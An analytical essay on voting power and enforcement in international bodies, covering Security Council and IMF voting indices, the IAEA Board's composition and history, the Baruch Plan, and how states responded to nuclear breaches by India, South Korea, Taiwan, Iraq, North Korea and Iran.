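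A great power has much less voting power when a second one holds as many votes. A state with 40 of 100 votes has an index of 66 percent if 60 others have one vote each. If two states have 40 votes each and 20 others have one, each large state's index is 26 percent. The small states then hold a fifth of the votes but nearly half of the power, because each large state needs them to outvote the other. Shapley and Shubik noticed that two equal large holders have less power per vote than small ones, and called the situation "highly unstable". It is unstable because the two large states could win every vote by combining.

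### The Security Council and the IMF

Article 27 of the UN Charter, which the United Nations' *Voting System* reproduces, requires nine of the Security Council's 15 votes, including those of all five permanent members, for any substantive decision. An elected member is therefore the pivot only if it joins ninth, after the five permanent members and three of the other nine elected ones. The 15 members can join in 15! orders (15! means 15 × 14 × 13 and so on down to 1). There are 84 ways to choose the three elected members, 8! orders for the eight members before the pivot and 6! for the six after it. An elected member's index is therefore 84 × 8! × 6! / 15!, which equals 4/2145, or 0.19 percent. The five permanent members split the remainder equally, so each has 421/2145, or 19.6 percent. On this measure, a permanent member has about 105 times the power of an elected one.

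Rushdi and Rushdi (2023) explain in *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Monotone Voting Systems* that a veto can always be rewritten as weights and a threshold. If each permanent member had 7 votes, each elected member had 1, and a motion needed 39, the Council would decide exactly as it does now. The permanent members would then hold 78 percent of the votes and 98 percent of the power.

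But a state that wants enforcement gains little from power in a body that seldom acts. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, distinguished the power to initiate action from the power to prevent it, and also measured the power of the whole body to act. One way to measure this is to calculate the share of all possible combinations of yes and no votes that would pass a motion. In the Security Council, 848 of 32,768 combinations would do so, or 2.6 percent. Without the vetoes, the nine-vote rule would raise this to 30 percent. Coleman concluded that the original Council of 11 members was nearly immobilised and that enlarging it to 15 made this worse. By the same measure, the enlargement reduced the share from 2.8 to 2.6 percent.

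The United States holds 16.49 percent of the votes at the IMF. Ordinary decisions need half the votes, but some important ones need 85 percent, and the United States can veto these because all the other members together hold only 83.51 percent. Petróczy measures power at the IMF with the Banzhaf index, which counts each possible combination of supporters once, regardless of the order in which they join. The United States has 23.26 percent of the power when the threshold is 50 percent, well above its share of votes, but only 2.90 percent when the threshold is 85 percent. Japan, China and Germany also have 2.90 percent at the higher threshold, although none of them has a veto, because most combinations that reach 85 percent only just reach it and would fall short without any one of the large members. The higher threshold therefore lets the United States block a decision but removes most of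 its advantage in getting one passed.

The two indices can give very different results. For a body in which one member has 20 percent of the votes and 250 small members share the rest equally, Petróczy puts the large member's power at 99.59 percent on the Banzhaf index and 25.10 percent on the Shapley–Shubik index. The Banzhaf calculation assumes that each small member votes independently and is equally likely to vote yes or no, so their votes nearly always cancel out and the large member decides. Any figure for voting power therefore depends on both the voting rule and an assumption about how coalitions form.

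### Abstentions and defaults

Many bodies, including the IAEA's Board, count only members "present and voting", which excludes those who abstain. The Board's 2026 resolution reporting Iran passed by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. It would have passed even under a two-thirds rule, which would have required 18 of the 26 votes cast. If the rule had required two thirds of all 35 members, the resolution would have needed 24 votes and failed by one. In *Absolute Voting Rules*, Vermeule (2005) calls rules that count every member "absolute". Under such rules, abstaining has the same effect as voting no.

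Abstention matters in the Security Council as well. The governments that drew up the Charter in San Francisco understood an abstention by a permanent member much like a vote against. A precedent set by the Soviet Union changed that, according to a book chapter called *The Security Council*, and an abstention no longer blocks a resolution. In 2020 the Council adopted resolution 2504 with only one permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining, as *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement will sit on the Security Council in 2022* recounts. A great power can thus let a measure pass without endorsing it, which the index of 19.6 percent does not reflect. It also cannot veto a procedural decision, according to Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* (2024).

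When a body rarely agrees, the default rule decides most outcomes. If each Security Council member voted yes or no by coin toss, about 97 percent of votes would leave things as they are. Changing the default, as the snapback clause on Iran did, can let a permanent member use its veto to keep sanctions in force instead of blocking them, even though every member has the same vote as before.

The WTO's rule on trade disputes has a similar effect, since the losing side can block a ruling only if the winner agrees. On a smaller scale, the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure* let the president of the General Assembly decide points of order. The president's decision stands unless a majority of those present and voting overrules it, so a tie leaves it in place.

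A default can also favour inaction. If an expert body's mandate expires on a fixed date, its supporters must win a vote to renew it, and a single veto is enough to end the body's work.

Intelsat, a satellite organisation founded in 1964, shows how a blocking right can weaken over time. Forethought reports that under its interim agreements, important decisions without unanimous support needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. After 60 days, the extra share fell to 8.5 percent for some of these decisions, which the United States could find without European votes, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them forever. States have to agree on such a clause in advance, and they can often guess whom it will favour.

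### Influence without votes

The IMF's Executive Board tries to reach consensus and rarely holds formal votes. *What Consensus?* (Gould, 2016) describes an abrupt rise in consensus decisions in a survey of 219 organisations. In principle, consensus gives each member the same power to block a decision, but *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) observes that members are not equally able to maintain a veto. A poor country that holds up a trade agreement may worry about losing aid or access to foreign markets.

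*In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002), by the legal scholar Richard Steinberg, describes how the United States and Europe shaped the drafts for trade talks in small meetings before the wider membership discussed them. The agenda therefore suited them, even though any member could object. When some GATT members resisted new commitments in the 1990s, the major traders left the old agreement and joined a new one, the WTO. Other countries had to follow or lose the benefits that GATT had given them in those markets, and some complained of coercion.

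In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), the political scientist Randall Stone describes a bargain in which weak states get a larger formal say than their power would justify, while the leading state gets informal control over the cases it cares about most. At the IMF, the United States has used its access to staff and management, and information that other members lacked, to get easier loan terms for countries important to it. Stone argues that the bargain lasts only while the leading state usually refrains from using that control, because otherwise the other states lose their reason to take part.

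Money can also influence how states vote. Eldar's *Vote-Trading in International Institutions* describes vote-trading as prevalent and notes that it often involves a rich country and a poor one. The poor country has more reason to sell its vote because the same payment is worth more to it. An equal vote may therefore give a weak state something to bargain with even when the vote does little to shape the decision.

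Power indices leave out all of this, as well as what the members want. In the group of three equal states, each has an index of one third, but one state would decide every case if the other two always disagreed, and none if they always agreed. For the Security Council, Godfrey has calculated the Shapley–Owen index, which takes the members' positions into account. For a body that does not yet exist, somebody would have to guess those positions. Coleman himself warned that an analysis of the rules could not predict behaviour, though he thought it was useful in making such predictions.

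States can also act outside the Security Council, as Israel and the United States did when they bombed Iran. The political scientist Erik Voeten argued in 2001 that this option also gives a superpower more bargaining power inside the Council. If the other members expect the superpower to act alone, they may prefer to authorise a milder action that they have some say over. France and Britain have the same veto as the United States, but few governments would expect either of them to attack Iran alone.

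## What negotiating records show about votes on nuclear energy

The best evidence of what governments want from a voting rule is in the archives, which record both what states demanded when they set up a new body and what they settled for. These documents can prove that a government set a certain condition for joining, but not that it would have stayed out if the others had refused, since negotiators gain by overstating what they require.

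### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give them up. Bernard Baruch made the offer in a speech to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946). He proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium, run every plant able to make bomb material in quantity, and license less dangerous work. Any such plant run by a government would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge its purpose. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system of control and punishment was in operation.

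Much of this came from a report of March 1946 named after two American officials, Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* credits the report mainly to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Baruch added the demand for punishment. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto action against a violator, including itself. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said, though he wanted to remove the veto only for atomic energy.

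He argued that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and that a long debate in the Council could use up the warning time. The delegates received the speech warmly in public, but Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reports that many of them privately criticised the veto clause as "unrealistic".

They had a point, because even if the other states could lawfully have voted to punish the Soviet Union or the United States without a veto, carrying out the punishment would still have meant war. Acheson wrote in his memoirs that the demand for sure punishment added nothing of value and was likely to drive the Soviet Union away.

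The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected the Baruch Plan on 24 July. Under the plan, the new authority would decide by majority vote and would not answer to the Security Council. Nuremberg Media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021) describes that majority as clearly American. This fits the UN's membership, since only six of its 51 founding members belonged to the Soviet camp, even counting Ukraine and Belarus, which had their own seats. In December 1946, ten members of the Commission voted for its first report, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

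The majority never gave up the ban on vetoes. A parliamentary paper of 1949, held by the National Library of New Zealand, records the provision that no government could use a veto "or otherwise" obstruct control or inspection. Columbia Journalism School's *1946* lists a similar ban on any veto that would protect a wilful violator. Neither ban took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the UN dissolved the Commission in 1952.

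The Baruch Plan may have failed for at least three reasons other than the dispute over voting. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a study of the IAEA's archives, describes six years of nearly fruitless debate about how much access inspectors would have and what they could measure. Moscow also wanted to ban and destroy the bombs before setting up controls, whereas Baruch's timetable left the American monopoly in place until the controls worked. Finally, Stalin may never have wanted a deal. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or desirable.

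One Soviet concession helps a little in choosing among these. In December 1946 Molotov accepted that the veto would not apply to the daily work of inspectors, although he still demanded it for punishment. The talks failed anyway, so voting on verification was probably not the main obstacle. But nobody ever offered Moscow the rest of the plan with its veto over punishment intact, so the record doesn't show whether the Soviet Union would have signed on those terms.

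### A board for a weaker agency

President Eisenhower tried again in 1953 with a much more modest idea, which became the IAEA. In August 1955 the United States sent 84 governments a draft statute that provided for a board of 16. Five seats would go to the most important contributors of technical help and nuclear material, and five to other leading producers and contributors. The whole membership would elect states to only the remaining six.

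Forty governments sent comments, which Mayhew quotes from the archives. Israel said it could not think of any major organisation with "so tortuous a method" for choosing its governing body. Burma feared a monopoly. Belgium, then a major supplier of uranium ore, replied that the Agency could not exist without the producers and that they deserved seats as a right. India's delegate warned that if a few industrial countries dominated the board, the atomic age would have "a colonial situation as bad or worse than any" before it.

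Twelve governments negotiated the compromise in Washington in early 1956. They settled on a board of 23 seats and divided the world into eight areas, largely following an Indian proposal. Ten members would be elected and 13 designated for their nuclear capability or supplies. Five of the designated seats went to the leading nuclear states, and five went to the most advanced state in each area that had none of those leading states. The other three were for producers of raw material and a provider of technical help.

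The list of the International Atomic Energy Agency's first board suggests that taking part in the negotiations mattered about as much as being a great power, although the outcome is usually described as a bargain between nuclear powers and poor countries. Eleven of the 12 negotiating governments received a designated seat, and the twelfth, Belgium, was on a short list of producers that would take turns. The geographic areas India had proposed guaranteed it a place, because it qualified as the most advanced state in South Asia.

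The founders also made sure that the agency could not start without most of the main nuclear states. The Statute could take effect only after 18 states had ratified it, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. Any three of those five could have blocked it by refusing to ratify, but neither superpower could have done so alone.

Moscow refused majority rule in 1946 and accepted it ten years later. Too much had changed in between for these two cases to establish why. Stalin was dead, the Soviet Union had its own bombs, and the new agency would not own any country's plants. The most obvious change was that the agency had little power to punish. It could withdraw its own help and report a breach to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto. Moscow may therefore have objected mainly to majority rule over punishment and been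 willing to accept it on other matters.

### Equal votes and unequal seats

The IAEA's Statute now fills the Board's 35 seats in two ways.

- The outgoing Board designates 13 members for one year. They are the ten "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", plus the most advanced member in each of the eight areas where none of the ten is located. At present that adds three.
- The General Conference, in which every member state has one vote, elects 22 members for two years. Latin America gets five of these seats, Western Europe and Africa four each, Eastern Europe three, the Middle East and South Asia two, and South East Asia and the Pacific and the Far East one each. The last two go to states from certain combinations of areas.

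Each Board member has one vote. Most decisions, including a finding that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, need a simple majority of those present and voting. Decisions on the size of the budget need a two-thirds majority, and the Board can decide by a simple majority to require two thirds for other questions. The General Conference requires a two-thirds majority for financial questions, amendments to the Statute and suspending a member.

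A great power's vote on the IAEA Board counts for no more than that of Angola, which joined in September 2026. The great power's advantage is that it never leaves, because the Board can designate the same state every year, while an elected state has to stand down after its two-year term. According to allAfrica's *Angola Elected Atomic Energy Agency Board Member*, the IAEA now has 182 members. Thirteen hold designated seats and, by Mayhew's count, 12 belong to no area and cannot stand for election. If the other 157 took equal turns in the 22 elected seats, each would be on the Board about one year in seven.

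The share of designated seats has changed a good deal since 1957:

| Board | Designated | Elected | Total | Designated share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 13 | 10 | 23 | 57% |
| 1963 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 52% |
| 1973 | 12 | 22 | 34 | 35% |
| Since 1984 | 13 | 22 | 35 | 37% |
| 1999 amendment, not in force | 18 | 25 | 43 | 42% |

In the early years, the designated members could pass an ordinary motion without any elected state's vote. Today they could only block a budget, and only if they voted together, which is hard to imagine in a group that includes the United States, Russia and China.

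### How the Board grew

The push for the first enlargement began at the 1956 conference on the Statute, when Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria moved to guarantee two elected seats for Africa and the Middle East. South Africa's delegate later recalled that the motion failed on a tied vote. He also described a "gentleman's agreement" among the drafters that the area would get a second seat anyway, but Morocco stood for a seat in 1957 and lost.

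Four years later the General Conference voted to add two elected seats, to give the area three in all. At the same session it again failed to elect an African candidate, which India's delegate called "somewhat amazing, to put it mildly". Ghana and Tunisia later sat with the Board as observers without a vote. A casting vote in 1956 might have made these later efforts unnecessary, but only if the person holding it had favoured the motion.

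The Soviet Union wanted a more radical change. In 1961 it complained of an "automatic voting majority" of the Western powers and their allies, and proposed giving a third of the seats each to socialist, capitalist and neutral countries. It never formally submitted this proposal. When the NPT gave the Agency a much larger job at the end of the 1960s, governments reopened the question of how to allocate seats, and by February 1970 they had eight competing proposals. Pakistan's idea of giving permanent seats only to the nuclear-weapon states found little support. The 25-member Board held five meetings on the subject and a special committee held more, but neither could agree on a text.

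The General Conference then adopted a Western-backed enlargement to 34 seats over Soviet opposition, by 54 votes to 9 with 13 abstentions. The amendment took effect in 1973, and the Soviet Union remained a member. This is fairly good evidence that an agency's members can outvote a great power on a constitutional amendment without driving it out. But the Soviet Union had a secure seat under either plan, so it lost little.

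China's entry was much easier. In 1984 the Board recommended an extra designated seat for it "unanimously and even without any discussion", according to a record of the time, and China has held it ever since. By then, African and Asian states had been asking for more elected seats for seven years. They argued that Africa had 25 of the 109 members in 1977 but only 15 percent of the seats. The United States replied that nuclear technology and financial support should count as well as geography. Bangladesh then accused it of inventing a new definition of fair distribution.

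Such arguments are hard to settle because each possible formula favours some states over others. In 1988 a working group considered dividing the seats by number of states, population, nuclear power, research capacity, production of raw material, or financial contributions. It concluded that no single factor was enough. An expert group in the 1990s found a fair amount of support for a list of criteria, but its members could not agree on how to weigh them.

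### The amendment of 1999

After 22 years of talks, the General Conference approved an amendment for a Board of 43 members on 1 October 1999. It is still not in force. Two thirds of all IAEA members have to accept it, and the IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) listed 68 acceptances in June 2025, against the 120 needed. The number needed has risen by about 1.3 a year since 2007 as new members have joined, and only about one state a year has accepted since 2017, so the gap is not closing.

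France and Britain have accepted the amendment, but the United States, Russia, China and India have not. Even if all four did, it would still need 48 more acceptances. Only eight African states have accepted it, although the African group campaigned for a larger Board for decades. No great power has a veto, because an amendment accepted by two thirds of members binds all of them, and a member that objects may withdraw. Great-power reluctance therefore explains at most part of why the amendment has not taken effect.

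A second condition, which may be harder to meet, is that the Board must adopt a list assigning every member state to one of the eight areas and the General Conference must confirm it, each by 90 percent of those present and voting. The high threshold gave Arab states the protection they had sought against Israel's inclusion in the Middle East and South Asia group. If every member voted, four states could defeat the list in the Board and 19 could defeat it in the Conference. Mayhew asked several governments whether a draft list existed. Some told him that the mere existence of one would be politically untouchable, and others said that there were several drafts.

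The informal area groups decide for themselves whom to admit, and a state that belongs to none cannot win an elected seat. Kazakhstan, the world's largest uranium producer, spent three decades trying to join one. In 2023 the General Conference passed a resolution on the problem by 99 votes to 2, with 16 abstentions. Its co-sponsors included the United States, China and every EU country, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan advocates for sovereign equality of IAEA member states* (2023). But the resolution could only encourage the groups to be flexible, and 17 states still had no area.

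Kazakhstan got further by announcing, before the General Conference of September 2025, that it would stand for the Far East seat against the Philippines, whose turn it was. After hurried talks on the conference floor, the group agreed to admit Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan unless anyone objected by November. Kazakhstan was admitted, and the Philippines took the seat. Twelve states still belonged to no group in September 2026, when the Conference met again and Timor-Leste became the agency's 182nd member.

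That meeting also showed how much depends on who votes. In June the Board had passed a US-backed resolution telling Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium (Oman Observer, *IAEA board passes resolution*, 2026). According to Iran's mission in Vienna, the wider membership elected Iran in September to the General Committee, which helps run the Conference, despite American efforts to prevent it. Press TV, an Iranian state outlet, reported the mission's account in *Iran wins IAEA General Committee seat* (2026). The post carries little power, but the vote shows that Washington cannot count on the membership as it usually can on the Board.

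### Money

The Agency divides its regular budget among members on the same principles as the UN, based mainly on national income. On the UN scale for 2025 to 2027, the United States pays 22 percent, China 20, Japan 7 and Germany 6. The American share at the IAEA has usually been higher, at about a quarter. Larger contributions do not bring extra votes, so a state that pays a quarter of the budget has one of the 35 votes on the Board. A state that falls two years behind on its contributions normally loses its vote.

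Some large contributors have also limited the regular budget and then paid voluntarily for the programmes they cared about. APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, from a network of Asia-Pacific security specialists, names the United States as a long-standing source of voluntary funding and China as a growing one. It warns that donors may gain too much influence over the Agency's priorities.

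A threat to cut funding can also affect a vote. Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA wraps annual conference with key nuclear resolutions* reports that American pressure led Iran, Russia and China to withdraw a draft resolution prohibiting attacks on nuclear sites at the September 2025 Conference. Diplomats told the Associated Press that Washington had raised the possibility of cutting its funding if the resolution passed. Voting records would not show this episode because the draft was withdrawn before a vote.

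### Nuclear safety after Fukushima

Governments have not given the Agency even the limited powers over reactor safety that it has over weapons. It can write safety standards, but under its Statute they apply only to its own work, to projects it assists, and to other activities when the states concerned ask. The Convention on Nuclear Safety adds only peer review, at a meeting every three years.

After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention to require countries to design and build plants so that even a serious accident would not contaminate the surrounding land for years. Countries would also have had to apply this aim to existing plants, which was the expensive part. In April 2014 the parties voted by a two-thirds majority to send the proposal to a special conference.

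The United States led the opposition, and Russia also objected. American officials argued that ratification would take many years and leave countries under different rules in the meantime, and that better peer review would achieve more. Supporters of the amendment suspected that the real worry was the cost of refitting old reactors. Both concerns may have played a part, but the public record does not show how much each one mattered.

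Rafael Grossi, then Argentina's ambassador, chaired the conference in Vienna in February 2015. If the parties could not reach consensus, two thirds of all the parties could adopt an amendment. But three quarters then had to ratify it, and it would have bound only the countries that did. The supporters could perhaps have won the vote, but they could not have changed the rules for American reactors, which were more than a fifth of the world's total. They settled for the nonbinding Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which the parties present adopted by consensus. It applies the Swiss aim to new plants and asks for "reasonably practicable" improvements to old ones.

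In July 2014 the European Union had put a similar aim into a directive that binds its members, including France with its 58 reactors, so a binding rule was possible among countries that wanted one. The Swiss and their allies chose to give up a binding rule to keep the United States in a single worldwide text.

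## What happened when states broke nuclear rules

The dispute over reactor safety ended in a compromise because nobody could make the United States refit its reactors. Governments have had more success against weaker states, though not reliably. The table briefly answers four questions about each of the main cases. Canada held that India's test broke a supply agreement, but the test did not break the NPT, which India has never joined. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programs before building a bomb.

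| Case | Who detected it | Who decided | Who paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 1974 | India announced its own test | Canada, then a group of suppliers | Exporters, in lost sales | India kept its bomb and lost most foreign supplies until 2008 |
| South Korea, 1974–76 | American officials | The United States | The United States, France and Canada | Seoul cancelled a plutonium plant |
| Taiwan, 1976–88 | IAEA inspectors and American intelligence | The United States | The United States, at little cost | Taiwan shut its research reactor |
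| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Inspectors and a defector, after a war | The Security Council | A US-led coalition and the Iraqis themselves | The weapons programme ended, and the United States invaded anyway |
| North Korea, from 1993 | IAEA inspectors, with American satellite images | The IAEA Board, the Security Council and the United States | South Korea, Japan, the United States and China | An eight-year freeze, then bombs |
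| Iran, 2002–15 | An exile group, then IAEA inspectors | The Board and the Security Council | The United States, Europe and Iran's oil customers | A deal that limited enrichment |
| Iran, since 2018 | IAEA inspectors | The United States alone, then the Board and three European states | The United States, Israel and the Iranians | No inspections at the bombed sites |

### India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

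On 18 May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a research reactor supplied by Canada, which used heavy water from the United States. India had promised to use both only for peaceful purposes. It said it had kept the promise, but Canada disagreed and cut off nuclear assistance within days. The United States kept sending fuel to the power station at Tarapur until a 1978 law made this difficult. France took over the supply in 1982, so the American restrictions did not cut Tarapur off from fuel.

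The main sellers had already begun to close that gap. By 1975 the United States, the Soviet Union and five other governments were meeting in London, and the group they formed became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992 its members have agreed to sell reactors and fuel only to states that accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. The group decides by consensus and has no inspectors or penalties of its own, so each government enforces the rules by refusing export licences. This didn't disarm India, which tested more bombs in 1998, but it left India so short of uranium that by 2008 its power reactors were running at about half their capacity.

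The United States, which had done the most to organise the group, then asked it to exempt India. The Bush administration wanted India as a partner and argued that the deal would bring more Indian reactors under inspection. Critics replied that the deal rewarded a state for staying outside the NPT, and that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand could each have blocked the exemption and held out almost to the end, but all three gave way after heavy American lobbying.

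When India applied to join the group in 2016, the same rule worked against Washington. China insisted that the members first agree on terms for all states outside the NPT, which would include its ally Pakistan. India pointed out that France had belonged to the group long before it joined the NPT. China's own conduct also weakened its case somewhat, because it had been building reactors in Pakistan. It argued that the contracts predated its membership, but this was disputed. Still, China was powerful enough to keep objecting, unlike the three small states.

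### Pressure on allies

South Korea began seeking nuclear weapons in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew 20,000 troops from the peninsula. It arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France and a research reactor from Canada. American officials, alarmed by India's nuclear test, noticed the pattern in these purchases. They threatened to hold up loans for a power reactor and warned that the whole security relationship was at risk. They also put pressure on the sellers. Seoul cancelled the French plant in January 1976.

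Taiwan had a Canadian research reactor of the same type as India's. IAEA inspectors and American intelligence grew suspicious of it, and in 1976 Taiwan promised Washington not to reprocess fuel. Taiwan secretly resumed work in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior scientist at its nuclear institute who had been informing the CIA, fled to the United States. Washington demanded that Taiwan close the reactor, and Taiwan did so within months. About half of Taiwan's electricity came from nuclear plants that ran on American-supplied fuel, and its defence depended on American arms.

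No international body decided either case. Taiwan had lost its seat in the IAEA in the early 1970s, so even its safeguards depended on an arrangement with the United States. The two cases also show that the public-goods model needs correcting. In that model, a leading state overlooks an ally's breach if punishing it would lose the leader too many bases or too much goodwill, but an ally that cannot defend itself or run its power stations without the leader is about the easiest state to coerce.

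The leader can still choose to be lenient. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000 without telling the IAEA. The agency's Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance. The quantities were tiny and South Korea cooperated, which may be enough to explain the Board's decision. Iranian diplomats have cited the contrast with their own case as proof of a double standard.

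### Iraq

Iraq belonged to the NPT, and inspectors visited its declared plants twice a year without finding anything wrong. A defector and a new team of inspectors exposed a large secret enrichment programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Parts of the programme were next to buildings the IAEA had been inspecting. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 turned a drifting programme into a determined and hidden one.

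All five permanent members voted for the ceasefire resolution of April 1991, which obliged Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and let inspectors destroy what they found. The United States flew spy planes for the inspectors and kept forces nearby. Iraqi oil money later paid most of the inspectors' bills. Ordinary Iraqis suffered most from the enforcement, through the trade embargo. By 1998 the IAEA could find no sign that Iraq was still able to make material for a bomb.

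The embargo had no end date, and lifting it required a vote, so the United States and Britain could keep it in force by veto, much as they could later under snapback. France and Russia wanted to reward Iraq's progress, but American officials suggested that sanctions would stay until Saddam Hussein left power. Iraq then had little reason to keep cooperating, and it stopped in late 1998. Punishment that continues by default can weaken enforcement if the target concludes that compliance will not end it.

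Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and found no revived nuclear programme. The United States, the leading state, did not believe that enforcement had worked, and it invaded with Britain in March 2003 after the UN Security Council would not authorise war. American investigators later concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991, which showed that enforcement had worked.

### North Korea

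IAEA inspectors detected North Korea's breach in 1992 through chemical analysis of plutonium and waste samples, which did not match the country's account of how often it had separated plutonium. American satellite photographs then pointed to two hidden waste sites. North Korea refused access and announced that it would leave the NPT. On 1 April 1993 the IAEA's Board found the country in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council, with 28 votes in favour, China and Libya against, and four abstentions.

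The Council only asked North Korea to reconsider, and China abstained even on that. The United States considered bombing the reactor but negotiated a deal in 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium work under IAEA monitoring, and in return a consortium was to build it two power reactors. The United States supplied heating oil, while South Korea and Japan agreed to pay for most of the construction. South Korea alone spent more than a billion dollars. Because the freeze held for eight years, this case comes closest to costly enforcement paid for by middle powers, although the United States had to negotiate it.

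The Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea broke down in late 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA Board reported it to the UN Security Council again in February 2003, this time with no votes against, and the Council did nothing. After North Korea tested a bomb in October 2006, the Council imposed sanctions unanimously. By the end of 2017, North Korea had tested six bombs and the Council had banned most of its exports. China, which accounted for over 90 percent of North Korea's trade, gave up more trade than any other country.

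The sanctions on North Korea had no expiry date, but the panel of experts that reported on violations needed a new mandate every year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal. China abstained, and the other 13 members voted in favour. Russia argued that the panel had become a tool of the West and that the sanctions themselves should come up for regular review. Britain said Russia cast the veto because it had been receiving North Korean missiles for its war in Ukraine, and repeated this during the debate on Iran reported in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). In October 2024 eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team. It can publish its findings, but neither Russia nor China takes part.

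### Iran's first referral

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed two undeclared nuclear sites, and inspectors established that Iran had concealed enrichment work for 18 years. The United States wanted to send the case to the Security Council. Britain, France and Germany preferred to negotiate, and in 2003 they persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment. When that arrangement collapsed in 2005, the Board voted on the case.

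| Board vote on Iran | For | Against | Abstaining | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005: non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | Both abstained |
| February 2006: report to the Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | Both in favour |
| June 2024: demand for cooperation | 20 | 2 | 12 | Both against |
| June 2025: non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | Both against |
| September 2026: report to the Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | Both against |

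Each motion had the support of more than half of all 35 members, so no tie-breaker was needed. The main difference between the votes was how Russia and China acted. In 2006 they had agreed with the Western powers beforehand, and their support continued in the Security Council. India also voted against Iran in 2005 and 2006, while it was seeking its nuclear exemption. The American ambassador in Delhi had warned publicly that Congress would drop the deal if India did not vote against Iran. Suppliers can therefore use their leverage to win votes as well as compliance.

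Between 2006 and 2010 the Council passed six resolutions on Iran. Russia and China weakened the drafts, then voted for all six. Iran argued that the NPT gave it a right to enrich, that it had suspended enrichment voluntarily, and that nobody punished Israel, which has nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty. Iran stopped applying the stricter inspection rules soon after the Board's report. It went from a few hundred centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, to about 19,000 by 2013.

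The sanctions that hurt Iran most came from outside the UN. Under American law, foreign banks that dealt with Iran risked penalties. The European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012, and Japan, South Korea and India cut their purchases. Iran's oil exports fell by about half. In 2013 Iranians elected a president who had promised to end the country's isolation, and the United States stopped insisting that Iran give up enrichment entirely. Because the sanctions and the American concession both preceded the 2015 deal, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to it.

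### Five votes out of eight

Under the deal, which is annexed to the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015), Iran kept 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium at Natanz. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and to hold at most 300 kilograms of it. Inspectors could visit Natanz every day. Sites that Iran had not declared were harder to inspect, because a government with something to hide can remove the evidence while it argues over access.

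The negotiators set a 24-day timetable for such disputes. Iran and the Agency had 14 days to agree on access. If they failed, a Joint Commission had seven days to advise on what Iran must do, and Iran had three more to do it. The Commission had eight members: Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. It normally decided by consensus, but under *Annex IV*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), five votes could settle a dispute over access.

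There were exactly five Western members. If all five voted together, Iran, Russia and China could not protect a suspicious site. But any one of the five could protect it by refusing to vote with the rest, so the rule left each Western member with a kind of veto.

The negotiators did the reverse for purchases. One objection from another member was normally enough to stop Iran from importing sensitive nuclear equipment, because only a consensus of the Commission could override the objection. Once the Commission had recommended a sale, however, it went through unless the Security Council adopted a resolution against it within five working days, so a permanent member could protect the sale by vetoing the resolution. The deal made inspections easy to order and purchases hard to approve, which fits the mistakes that the Western states feared most.

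Nobody has reported a vote on access, though the Commission kept its work confidential. Perhaps the prospect of losing a vote made Iran more cooperative, or perhaps no dispute was serious enough to need one. The Commission could not force Iran to let inspectors in. If five members voted for access and Iran still refused, the remaining remedy was to bring back sanctions.

### The leading state walks out

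On 8 May 2018 President Trump withdrew from the deal, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Nuclear Agreement and U.S. Exit*, his officials argued that sanctions relief gave Iran money for harmful activities in the region and that the deal did not restrict Iran's missiles. They also objected that the main limits would expire. None of these objections concerned a breach of the enrichment limits.

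The Stimson Center's *An acute power imbalance helped doom the Iran nuclear deal* argues that a 2015 American law let Washington leave the Iran nuclear deal without cause and without consequences for Americans. The deal was also lopsided. A Western state could bring back UN sanctions if it thought Iran had cheated, while Iran's only useful remedy for suspected Western cheating was to stop complying. Iran could also have complained to the Security Council, but that would automatically have led to sanctions on Iran.

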